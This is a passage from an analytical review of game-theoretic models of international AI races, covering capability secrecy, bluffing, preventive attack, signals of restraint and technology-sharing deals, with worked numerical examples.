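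By the same formulas, if μ is at least 1 + e, public information is riskier than private whenever μ exceeds ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e). At an enmity of 0.5, this threshold is about 1.67. Emery-Xu and colleagues print the condition with (1 + e) cubed, both in the journal article and in an earlier draft, which would raise the threshold to about 2.42. That looks like a misprint, because the cubed version implies that public information is safer at μ = 2, yet the risks there are 23 percent with public information and 19 percent with private.

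Private information can be dangerous even if the teams barely care who wins. With an enmity of 0.01 and μ = 1, the risk is 34 percent when capabilities are private and 1 percent when they are public. A weak team that slowed down would lose to a slightly weaker and even more reckless one, so it keeps its safety low despite having almost no enmity toward its rival. This result depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, which includes luck, safety rises to its maximum as enmity disappears.

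Adding teams can also have opposite effects under public and private information. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five raises the risk under public information from 8 to 19 percent, because the top two are more likely to be close. Under private information, it cuts the risk from 2 to 0.5 percent, because the best of five teams is rarely weak. But when μ is 1, five teams are more dangerous than two under private information as well.

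In every row of the table, the safest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that this was close to the real situation, since AI developers knew their own resources but had little idea how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Such ignorance is hard to turn into a policy, because governments can decide what to tell each other but can't easily avoid learning about their own programmes. For states that already know roughly where they stand, the useful comparison is between private and public information.

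### Adding luck to the race

In the original model, the team with the higher score wins even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the set-up, with two states, but let the weaker performer win sometimes. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

This is a contest function, a rule that turns performance into a chance of winning. The number m is decisiveness, or how strongly a lead affects that chance. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, 88 percent if m is 20 and 99 percent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

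Decisiveness should be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when they are improving something they already understand. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much closer an extra year's work would bring them. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take.

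A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because giving up the same amount of safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for races with no information and with private information. For public information, they prove only that extremely decisive races are riskier than extremely indecisive ones, though their simulations show risk rising sharply between these extremes.

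Making capabilities public makes states more cautious when their capabilities are far apart and more reckless when they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues match these effects to missile and satellite programmes of the 1950s, but they use their model to explain why decisiveness determines which effect is larger.

When two equally capable states know they are equal, each weighs the extra chance of winning from cutting safety against the extra chance of disaster. The model then gives a safety level of s = 2/(me), capped at 1, which is complete safety. With an enmity (e) of 0.9, both states are completely safe when decisiveness (m) is about 2.2 or less. Safety falls to 0.37 when m is 6 and to 0.11 when m is 20. If luck plays a large part in who wins, cutting safety adds little to a state's chances, so even closely matched states can be careful.

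As decisiveness falls from a high level, states respond more slowly under private information, so risk drops faster when capabilities are public. The winner and the loser are usually far enough apart that a little more luck hardly changes the stronger state's chance of winning at first. A weak state also cannot tell whether its rival is strong, in which case cutting corners is pointless, or about as weak as itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues chart an example with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, in which openness is riskier than secrecy when decisiveness (m) is above about 6 and safer when it is below.

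The threshold of 6 would change with μ and enmity, and nobody knows how to measure m for a real technology. The extra danger from openness must almost vanish again as m becomes very large, because the formulas for unlimited decisiveness give a risk of about 49.5 percent under both private and public information at these settings. With no information, the corresponding risk is 20 percent.

High decisiveness alone also doesn't make openness dangerous. In the earlier example with an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the higher score always wins, yet public information is still safer by 14 percentage points. Secrecy is safer only if the race is decisive and either enmity is high or capability counts for much more than corner-cutting.

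Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should favour openness early in a technology's development and secrecy near the end. This advice would be hard to apply to AI, because the two sides would have to agree on which stage they had reached, and expert forecasts differ by decades. The model also assumes that both states know how decisive the race is. If they don't know this, a state that doesn't believe the race is nearly over might still cut corners because it thinks its rival believes so.

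The risk also depends on whose mistakes can cause the disaster. In the basic model, only the winner's safety counts. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model by making overall safety a weighted average of the two states' choices. This seems closer to AI development, where a laggard's experiments could go wrong well before anyone has won. Each state then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, so it chooses less safety. In the example above, if both states' choices count equally, the risk with no information and unlimited decisiveness rises from 20 to 56 percent. In simulations with public information, the risk also grows with the weight on the loser's safety.

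### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in their working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a close race can be much safer than one in which a capable laggard is slightly behind. This challenges the idea that close races are the dangerous ones, on which the case against openness largely rests.

In their model, the race lasts for many periods. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both states can see and which may rise by chance at the end of a period. A state can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. Deploying the most powerful version it can build is risky because the state has had little time to understand it. A state at level 2 can instead deploy a level 1 version, which is less powerful but safer than it would be for a state that has only just reached level 1. At level 3, the technology is completely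 safe and always works.

One of the paper's charts assumes an 11 percent chance of disaster each time a state tries the most powerful version it can build, and a 1 percent chance if it stays one level below. Suppose each attempt with a level 1 version has a 14 percent chance of ending the race, by victory or disaster. A laggard at level 1 then has an 11 percent chance of disaster and only a 3 percent chance of victory per attempt. If enmity is 0.9, it still prefers this gamble to letting a level 2 leader win, and the overall risk of disaster is about 41 percent. If the laggard first catches up to level 2, both states deploy the safer version and the risk falls to about 7 percent.

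If enmity is 0.3 and the other settings stay the same, the laggard does not gamble. The risk is then about 7 percent whether the states are tied or one is ahead, though it is very slightly higher when they are tied.

Stafford and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, whether the gap or the tie is riskier depends on the product of enmity and the chance that a level 1 version ends the race. When the product is large, the gap is riskier. At intermediate values the tie is riskier, and when the product is very small, neither carries any risk. They get similar results with more than two states, and when a disaster harms only the state that caused it. A laggard with little chance of winning stays out of the race, so helping it catch up could raise the risk at first and lower it only as the gap closed further.

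The later model disagrees with the earlier ones mainly because it treats catching up differently. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a stronger laggard is only a bigger threat, and the leader must give up safety to stay ahead. In the later model, a laggard that learns more can also achieve the same performance at less risk. Which model fits AI better depends on whether the knowledge that makes systems more capable also helps developers control them.

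The model cannot directly show the effect of secrecy, because both states always see each other's capability level. Stafford and colleagues, however, consider a future in which spying leaves the great powers with few secrets. That openness would spread know-how as well as reveal who had it. Bitter rivals brought to the same level might take fewer risks than a leader and a frustrated laggard. But openness could also turn hopeless laggards into capable ones, and a state with a brief lead would have a reason to use it before it disappeared.

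Even knowledge about safety can increase risk-taking. In another example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of disaster is below about 17 percent per attempt. Above that, the laggard holds back, and above about 20 percent the leader waits too. Research that lowered the danger from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to take risks they had been avoiding. At higher enmity, states are more likely to be taking those risks already, so the same research is more likely to help.

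### What the race models leave out

The states cannot bargain in any of these three models. A state that learns it is far ahead cannot pay its rival to stay out, and two states that learn they are close cannot agree to slow down. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it makes little sense to treat the result as something the states divide between them when winning could shift power so suddenly. They also suggest that if agreements were possible, information would have another role, because each state could make its own restraint depend on what it saw the other do.

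The states cannot attack each other either. This matters most for the reassuring result that a laggard gives up when it learns it is far behind, which lets the leader proceed safely. Powell's argument about shifting power implies that the same laggard might prefer to strike while it still can. Public information could then make a preventive attack more tempting in the same cases where it reduces accidents. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage and pre-emptive strikes to a series of games between the United States and China, and finds that the possibility of strikes makes competition less stable.

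In the first two models, chance determines each state's capability before the race begins. A state that learns it is slightly behind can cut safety but cannot hire more researchers or build more data centres. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that technology races are too short for states to increase their military budgets much. Their account of the atomic bomb fits poorly with that argument, because American leaders greatly increased funding once success looked likely, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project used 0.4 percent of national income. If disclosure can set off a spending race, its effects may differ considerably from those in the model.

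The states also cannot choose what they reveal, so the models do not cover bluffing or partial disclosure. Information goes from private to public for both states at once, which also excludes the case where one state successfully spies on its rival's capability while keeping its own hidden.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues can at least show which states would gain if both sides revealed their capabilities. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, states of every capability expect to do better under mutual disclosure. With an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, states with a capability of 1 or less are indifferent and stronger ones expect to lose. A state with the highest possible capability then expects a payoff of 1 under secrecy, because it can be completely safe and still win, but only 0.75 under mutual disclosure, because it would have to rush if it saw that its rival was close. A strong state may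 therefore have good reason to refuse a transparency agreement even if it has no plans to cheat.

### Newer models mostly assume a known gap

Many AI race models from 2025 and 2026 do not examine hidden capability. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries with the same information, the same payoffs and an equal chance of winning if they choose the same speed. Each can develop AI at a normal pace or accelerate. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if the extra chance of coming first is worth more than the shared harm from riskier AI. If coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent, the gain is 20. Both countries accelerate when the shared harm is below 20. When it is above 20, mutual caution is also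 stable, but each country needs to be confident that the other is being cautious. The paper lists private information as a possible addition to the model.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes a capability gap, but both sides know its size. Each state chooses either to pause work on superintelligence or to race, and a win by a racing state carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The paper's main question is how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to the value of winning safely, for pausing to be in each state's own interest.

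Whether rival states will pause depends heavily on the capability gap between them. In the "Informed Enemies" setting, the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty. Suppose a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. If the states are level, a mutual pause is stable, since neither gains by breaking it while the other keeps to it. If the leader is 0.2 ahead on the model's scale, it prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard prefers to race. A catastrophe would have to be about 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good before the laggard would join the pause. Two states that wrongly believed they were level could therefore sign a moratorium that the laggard would want to break once it learned it was behind.

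Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about the gap to future work, but they expect it to make a moratorium stable in more situations. They cite Armstrong and colleagues, whose model offers limited support for this. In that model, hiding capabilities reduces risk when enmity is high but can increase risk when enmity is lower. Both results also concern how much safety racing states choose, not whether they would stop racing.

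*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) comes closer to addressing the effect of information, but only in a verbal argument added to a model without hidden capability. In the model, two equal states decide whether to deploy AI first. A disaster would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so its size does not affect a state's choice between going first and going second. States may then deploy even when they expect to lose by doing so. This reasoning assumes that if one state holds back, the other deploys immediately with the same chance of disaster. If waiting allowed more time for safety research, the size of the disaster would matter.

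Tan argues that reliable monitoring would calm the early part of a race, because a leader could see that its rival was years away and take its time. Near the end, a laggard could learn from the same monitoring that it was about to lose, and respond by deploying an unsafe system first. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly advise being open early and secretive late, but Tan would keep the monitoring and add a guarantee that the loser receives part of the gains.

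Two recent models include important private information. *Demonstrating Restraint* hides the leader's intentions but not its capability. Fudenberg and Koh hide capability and find that this makes restraint harder to sustain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a later model of racing laboratories, cites their result but keeps each laboratory's share of research fixed.

Fudenberg and Koh view secrecy less favourably than Armstrong and colleagues do, partly because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react to each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' older model, each team chooses its safety level once, so there is no restraint for secrecy to undermine.

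## Models of overstatement, concealment and preventive attack

The race models take what each state knows as given, but real governments can exaggerate their progress, hide it or refuse to discuss it. They can also use force. Whether a government exaggerates or hides its progress depends on how it expects its rival to react, and a rival that draws the wrong conclusion may attack a programme that was no threat to it.

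### Which way a state bluffs

A state has reason to overstate its progress if its rival would respond by making concessions or dropping out, as Nikita Khrushchev hoped when he exaggerated Soviet missile strength. It has reason to hide its progress if the rival would attack or race harder. Suppose a laggard far from transformative AI could pass for one that is close. It would gain 30 points if the leader made concessions and lose 60 if the leader attacked. Bluffing is worthwhile only if the laggard believes the probability of concessions is greater than two-thirds.

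How large a state wants the gap to look also depends on whether the two states are bargaining or racing. In the earlier examples, a laggard wanted to look close when it was bargaining and far behind when it was racing. A racing leader also wants the gap to look large, since a laggard that thinks it cannot win has no reason to cut safety.

Strong states may hide their strength even when showing it would bring a better deal. In the model in Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010), a strong state sometimes pretends to be weak during bargaining so that its opponent will be badly prepared if war breaks out.

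In the earlier close/far example, a close laggard won half of all conflicts, which made a conflict worth 0.4 to it after costs. Suppose that surprising the leader raised the laggard's chance of winning to 0.7. Fighting would then be worth 0.6, so the laggard would rather keep quiet than prove its strength and accept an offer of 0.4. The leader therefore can't treat silence as a sign of weakness, and it remains uncertain how strong the laggard is.

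Slantchev's motivating case is China's entry into the Korean War. American officials consulted allies, flew reconnaissance missions and studied the Chinese press, and concluded that China would stay out. According to Slantchev's 2008 slides, they estimated in late November 1950 that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in North Korea, when there were over 300,000 troops. China had given up any chance of deterring the Americans in order to surprise them. Slantchev quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling, who found this choice hard to explain. In AI, states should have the strongest motive to hide abilities that a rival could neutralise once it knew of them, such as the ability to exploit a particular software flaw.

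*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with one adversary that would attack it for being weak and another that would attack it for becoming strong. Saddam Hussein faced something like this with Iran and the United States. In equilibrium, the country may leave both adversaries unsure of its strength, depending on how hawkish they are and how accurate their intelligence is.

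### Deliberate ambiguity

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a confrontation between a big power and a small one that might secretly have weapons of mass destruction. The small power can refuse inspections to leave its rival uncertain whether it has them. They find that this ambiguity substitutes for real weapons, because it gives the small power less reason to build any. But it also deprives the big power of information, which can lead to serious mistakes.

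A much simpler example than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose the big power gains 10 by attacking an unarmed small power and loses 30 by attacking an armed one. An unarmed small power loses 20 if attacked, and an armed one loses nothing. Arming costs the small power between 0 and 40, with every value equally likely, and only the small power knows the exact cost.

If inspectors reveal which small powers are armed, the big power attacks all the others. A small power then arms whenever arming costs it less than 20, so half of them do. Without inspections, the big power is willing to attack only if it thinks the chance that a small power is armed is at most 25 percent. In equilibrium, a quarter of small powers arm and the big power attacks half the time. Attacks are as common as with inspections and half as many states are armed, but one attack in four hits an armed state.

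In this example, small powers do better without inspections. A small power that would never find it worthwhile to arm expects to lose 10 without inspections and 20 with them. The big power does worse without them, averaging 0 instead of 5. A state that refuses inspectors may therefore be hiding only that it is weak.

Baliga and Sjöström also allow cheap talk, and find that the small power's messages can trigger inspections when the big power values inspections most. The small power has no reason to lie only if the tough messages that make inspections more likely also imply a greater risk that it is arming.

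This argument only partly applies to AI, because it holds only if the hidden weapon can deter an attack. A finished AI system with military uses might do that, but an unfinished one can't, so a state that keeps its rival guessing about how close it is to finishing may provoke an attack.

### When an attack looks worthwhile

A government considering a preventive attack compares what it expects to lose by letting its rival finish with the cost of acting now. Let q be the chance that the rival will finish first if left alone, L the loss this would cause, s the chance that a strike would prevent it, and C the cost of the strike, including any retaliation. The strike pays if

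s × q × L > C.

Suppose a laggard would lose 100 points if the leader got transformative AI first. A strike would succeed 80 percent of the time, but the laggard would lose 30 points by launching it. The laggard attacks if it thinks the leader has more than a 37.5 percent chance of finishing first. If it could instead launch a deniable cyberattack that worked 20 percent of the time and lose only 2 points by doing so, it would attack at any chance above 10 percent. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, warns that defences do little to discourage attackers who lose little by trying, even when an attack is very unlikely to succeed.

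With s, L and C fixed, the decision depends on q, the laggard's belief about when the leader will build transformative AI. Suppose the laggard needs three more years to build it. The leader is either near, and will finish in two years, or distant, and will finish in six. The laggard thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the leader is near. It can strike only now, because the leader is about to disperse and harden its data centres. Because the chance is only 20 percent, the laggard holds back.

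Then its spies report an enormous training run. At this stage, 90 percent of near leaders would have started one, but so would 30 percent of distant leaders, for ordinary commercial reasons. The laggard now puts the chance that the leader is near at 43 percent (0.18 divided by 0.42). That is high enough for it to attack, even though the leader is still more likely to be distant. The laggard's average estimate of the leader's arrival date has moved only from 5.2 years to 4.3, which is still later than the laggard's own arrival date.

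If the leader is distant, the attack is a mistake, since the laggard would have finished three years ahead without it. Such attacks happen in 24 percent of all cases and make up 57 percent of attacks. In another 2 percent of cases, the leader is near but the spies see nothing, so the laggard waits and loses.

Better intelligence does not reduce the number of attacks steadily. The results change as follows if the alarming sign becomes a better guide, because fewer distant leaders show it:

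| Distant leaders that show the sign | Laggard's belief that a leader showing it is near | Cases that end in attack | Cases that end in attack on a distant leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | 39% | 46% | 28% |
| 30% | 43% | 42% | 24% |
| 10% | 69% | 26% | 8% |
| 0% | 100% | 18% | 0% |

When the intelligence is poor, the laggard never trusts it enough to attack. Attacks are most common when the evidence is just good enough to act on, and they become rarer as the evidence improves further. A small increase in openness between two very secretive states could therefore be worse than none. The example exaggerates the danger in one respect, because a laggard that could wait another year would often learn that the leader was distant.

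### Uncertain dates and hidden programmes

*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) adds uncertainty about the timing of power shifts to a full bargaining model. Two states bargain over a stream of benefits for a potentially unlimited number of periods. In each period, either state may by chance acquire a new military technology, which raises its probability of winning a war. Fearon and Powell had assumed that states foresee shifts in power perfectly. In Bas and Coe's model, states know only the odds, so they may attack when no shift would have come, or hold back shortly before a large one. Bas and Coe suggest that the United States did little to protect its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s partly because it expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb.

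Neither state needs to hide anything for these errors to occur, so even AI rivals that shared everything they knew could make them.

When one state already has the technology, war is more likely if the expected shift in power is large, probable and durable. Durability matters because a laggard that expects to copy the leader's system quickly has much less reason to attack. In the strike example, suppose the laggard loses 10 points for every year it spends behind a leader with transformative AI. If it has a 10 percent chance of catching up each year, it expects to be behind for ten years and to lose 100 points. If the chance is 50 percent, it expects to be behind for two years and to lose 20. A strike that would lose the laggard 30 points would then not be worthwhile, even if the leader were certain to finish first.

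Bas and Coe also find that war can begin before either state has the technology. If both expect a war as soon as one of them acquires it, they have less to gain by waiting, and the state less likely to acquire it first may prefer to fight at once. In Fearon's model, power always shifts in the same direction, so the declining state fears a worse peace rather than a later war. When either state might gain the advantage, a state can also rationally attack now because it fears a future war.

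These results assume that states cannot enforce an arms control agreement or choose whether to pursue the technology. Bas and Coe defend this assumption for their historical cases by arguing that monitoring was too poor to catch cheating. If AI rivals can monitor each other better, the model may overstate the danger.

In Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden weapons programmes, one state chooses whether to invest and the other chooses whether to attack. As Bas and Coe describe the result, both choices can be unpredictable.

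Suppose a secret AI project costs a laggard 24 points. Unless the leader destroys it, the project brings the laggard 30 points and costs the leader 60. A strike always destroys the project, but it costs the leader 20 and the laggard 40, whether or not a project exists. The laggard would invest if the leader never struck, but if the leader always struck, the laggard would not invest and the leader would have nothing to strike. In the only equilibrium, the laggard invests one-third of the time and the leader strikes one-fifth, so two-thirds of the strikes hit a laggard that has no project.

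If the leader could see the investment, it would strike only a laggard that had invested, so the laggard would not invest and there would be no conflict. On average, the leader would be 20 points better off and the laggard 8. The laggard would therefore welcome inspectors, whereas the small power in the previous example would turn them away. The small power benefits when its rival thinks it might have weapons, because those weapons would protect it. The laggard's project would protect it only once complete, so until then the leader's suspicion only increases the risk of a strike.

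Bas and Coe point out that such models allow a state only one attempt to develop the weapons, so secrecy has no further use once its rival knows about the programme. The models fit AI imperfectly because the United States and China each know that the other is developing advanced AI, but mostly cannot see how far it has got. Hidden investment would better describe a military project that a government had kept separate from its commercial laboratories.

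### Speed, visibility and belief

Sarah Kreps argues in Kreps and colleagues that the main danger is a long period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which states cannot tell what their rivals can do, what they intend or what they would not tolerate. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would prefer that states move toward AGI quickly and visibly, so that each could follow the other's progress and form stable expectations. She also expects AGI itself to help prevent crises, for example by forecasting how a rival would interpret a blockade.

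Kreps combines speed and openness, but a state can have one without the other. She admits that a state may end up at a disadvantage if it discloses its progress while its rival conceals its own. In the strike example, openness prevents an attack on a distant leader, but a laggard that knows the truth still attacks a near leader. Visible progress reassures a rival only if the truth is less alarming than the rival had feared.

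Miles Brundage, in the same volume, sees danger in how quickly AI could transform the strategic situation. He thinks this could happen within weeks or months, so a government that believed it was about to lose its last chance to act might strike on incomplete information. The Cold War rivals, by contrast, had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and build contacts between their militaries. Brundage also expects governments to have only a rough view of each other's progress, because they can estimate a rival's computing power but not the algorithmic insights that determine how effectively it uses that power.

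Kreps and Brundage agree that misjudgement is a danger, but they disagree mainly about whether a fast race can be transparent. The volume's editors suggest that competitive pressure may make transparency less likely. The AI field moved from openness to secrecy as competition grew, which supports Brundage on this point. But a slower race would not remove the problem Kreps identifies unless states used the extra time to make their progress easier to check.

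In another chapter of the volume, Fearon argues that AGI would not enable a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, the loss from letting a rival finish first is smaller than many people fear. But Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe. If so, a government that wrongly expected a disarming strike might still attack to prevent it.

Mueller therefore advises a leader with an insecure rival not to oversell AGI's military potential. He doubts that Washington could control the impression anyway, because companies have strong reasons to make dramatic claims that attract investment. Foreign governments may not distinguish these claims from official ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. That research found that Chinese military researchers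 treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A company's exaggerated claims may therefore have the same effect on a rival state as a deliberate government bluff.

### How likely an attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, develop a framework for judging when the AI race might lead to preventive war. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, covers preventive attacks more generally. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four main variables:

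- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
- how effective different preventive strategies would be
- how much they would cost
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, including a future in which the stronger rival makes excessive demands

The first three correspond roughly to the terms of the condition above. The fourth affects the size of L, since a state loses less from a rival's success if it expects the rival to leave it alone. Burdette and Demelash expect the pressure to attack to be greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first.

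After considering three scenarios, they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The usual picture is the reverse, with a desperate laggard attacking the leader. The leader may be more likely to attack because it knows what AGI can do and may have new means of attack, while a laggard has to rely on a forecast. The Musket Wars in early 19th-century New Zealand are a parallel. Bas and Coe argue that Māori tribes with newly acquired firearms attacked tribes without them partly for preventive reasons.

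The low probability is a judgement about scenarios that have never occurred, so it deserves less weight than a frequency based on past cases. Clark infers from the framework that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack.

Other researchers think attacks are more likely, and some want states to threaten such attacks. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage any rival that made a bid for AI dominance. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that there is no obvious threshold at which a state should attack, and that intelligence on a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.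 He fears the two countries would watch each other with near paranoia and often misread what they saw.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so a rival would face no single moment of decision. That would weaken the motive for a sudden strike, but it could prolong the ambiguous period that worries Kreps. Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while improving their intelligence gathering and their resilience. He concedes that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality.

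Game theory alone cannot establish how likely an attack is, because its predictions depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses. In Root's simplest game between the United States and China, both countries choose sabotage, even though cooperation produces the most economic growth. Adding growing risks to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, makes cooperation possible.

A state can make an attack less attractive by reducing its chance of success. The later version of Burdette and Demelash's study, as Clark quotes it, recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. However, the transition to more resilient data centres could be risky. In the strike example, the laggard has to decide on weak evidence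 whether to attack, because the leader's data centres will soon be out of reach.

### Signalling restraint

A leader could also try to convince its rival that it would not misuse a decisive advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest examine how the United States might do this. Their standard is limited: the United States would promise not to threaten another country's survival, but could still compete with it in other ways. They sort costly signals into four kinds, according to when the sender pays and whether its later behaviour changes the cost:

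| Signal | When the leader pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | None | Spending that it cannot recover |
| Installment cost | Later | None | The upkeep of a foreign base |
| Reducible cost | Now | It recovers the cost | Assets that a third party holds as security |

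In the formal model introduced earlier, only the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and it sends a signal before the rival decides whether to attack. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a conflict, and an aggressive leader would gain 200 by exploiting its advantage.

A restrained leader would then accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid the conflict. An aggressive leader would accept up to 220, because avoiding the conflict also preserves its chance to dominate. It can therefore match any sunk cost a restrained leader would accept, so the rival learns nothing from the signal. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Costly signals normally work because an honest sender gains more from being believed than an impostor does, but here the impostor gains more.

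Tying hands and reducible costs can still work, because they make it unprofitable to break the promise. In the example, the penalty for breaking it must be at least 200. Even an aggressive leader then keeps its promise, so the rival has no reason to attack, although it still does not know which type of leader it faces.

A penalty that large is hard to find, because one that looks severe today may mean little to a state that AI has made much richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments might no longer be able to punish the United States.

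Reducible costs avoid some of these difficulties because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to punish. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. But the chips would have to be worth more to the United States than domination, and a state with a decisive advantage might be able to take them back by force.

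A penalty large enough to make the leader keep its promise now may not reassure a rival that expects the leader's aims to change. A new government may take office, or the same leaders may become more ambitious as they get closer to dominance. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. The rival attacks when p > c/V, where p is the chance that a restrained leader becomes aggressive enough to break its promise, c is the rival's cost of conflict and V is the rival's loss if the leader exploits its advantage. With a conflict cost of 20 and a loss of 100, the rival attacks if p is above 20 percent. If the chance of such a change were 5 percent each year, the cumulative chance would pass 20 percent within five years.

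This calculation assumes that the leader is sure to gain a decisive advantage. If the rival thought there was only a 50 percent chance of that, it would tolerate a 40 percent chance that the leader's aims would change. Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible when the outcome is uncertain, as it realistically would be, because the leader only has to keep the rival's fear below the level that would lead it to attack.

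Uncertainty about capability can help keep the peace, and a signal of restraint may reduce that uncertainty. Patell and Guest propose giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes derived from AI, but warn that this could also suggest to a rival that such weapons are on the way, and so increase the risk of the attack it was meant to prevent.

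## Models of technology sharing when research can be hidden

If a leader cannot make its promises believable, it can instead leave its rival strong enough to punish it for breaking them. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models a sharing deal based on this idea. The leader shares some of its technology, and the laggard stops its own attempt at transformative AI but keeps the ability to restart it. The model has many periods, so each state can respond to the other's past actions, which is not possible in the one-shot race models.

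### The terms of the deal

Each state has a stock of ordinary AI knowledge, counted in steps. The leader starts some steps ahead, and both states know how many. In every period, each state chooses whether to do research, which has a probability ν of gaining it one step and a separate probability φ of causing a failure, such as an accident. Both states then learn of any discoveries and failures, and the state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to give the other.

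Neither state knows how much knowledge transformative AI requires. Each step beyond the frontier has a probability θ of being enough to reach it, and the race ends when one state does. A laggard therefore cannot win while it is still repeating the leader's earlier discoveries.

A state loses 1 point for each period of research. It gains α points in every later period from a step that only it has, and α/2 from a step that both states have. If there is a failure, both states lose λ, whoever caused it. After the race, the winner gains τ points per period and the other state loses κ. A point in the next period is worth δ times as much as a point now.

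Under the deal, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it passes on one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. Once a discovery produces transformative AI, the leader shares nothing more. If the leader ever fails to share before then, or the laggard ever does research, both states race until the end, a kind of threat game theorists call a grim trigger.

The laggard receives tested technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. The leader is certain to win the race and no longer suffers from the laggard's failures. But the laggard accepts that it will lose, and in the model it cannot use force to prevent that. Stafford and Trager leave conflict and sabotage to later work, so their results cannot show whether a laggard that feared domination would prefer this deal to a preventive attack.

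### Why the gap can be too small or too large

In one of the paper's examples, δ is 0.95, ν is 0.4, θ is 0.1, α is 0.9, τ is 1 and κ is 4. The expected loss from failures, λφ, is 0.25 per period for each state doing research. A new discovery is worth 17.1 points today to a state that keeps it to itself, and 8.55 to each state if both have it. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 76 points, measured from the moment it loses.

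Solving the model with these numbers gives the payoffs below. They exclude income from knowledge the states already have, and the leader's payoffs apply just after it makes a discovery.

| Gap | Laggard keeps the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader stops sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 |

At a gap of 1, the laggard has a good chance of overtaking the leader, so it would rather race. At a gap of 3 or more, the leader is safe enough to keep its discovery and accept the race that follows. Both prefer the deal only at a gap of 2. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

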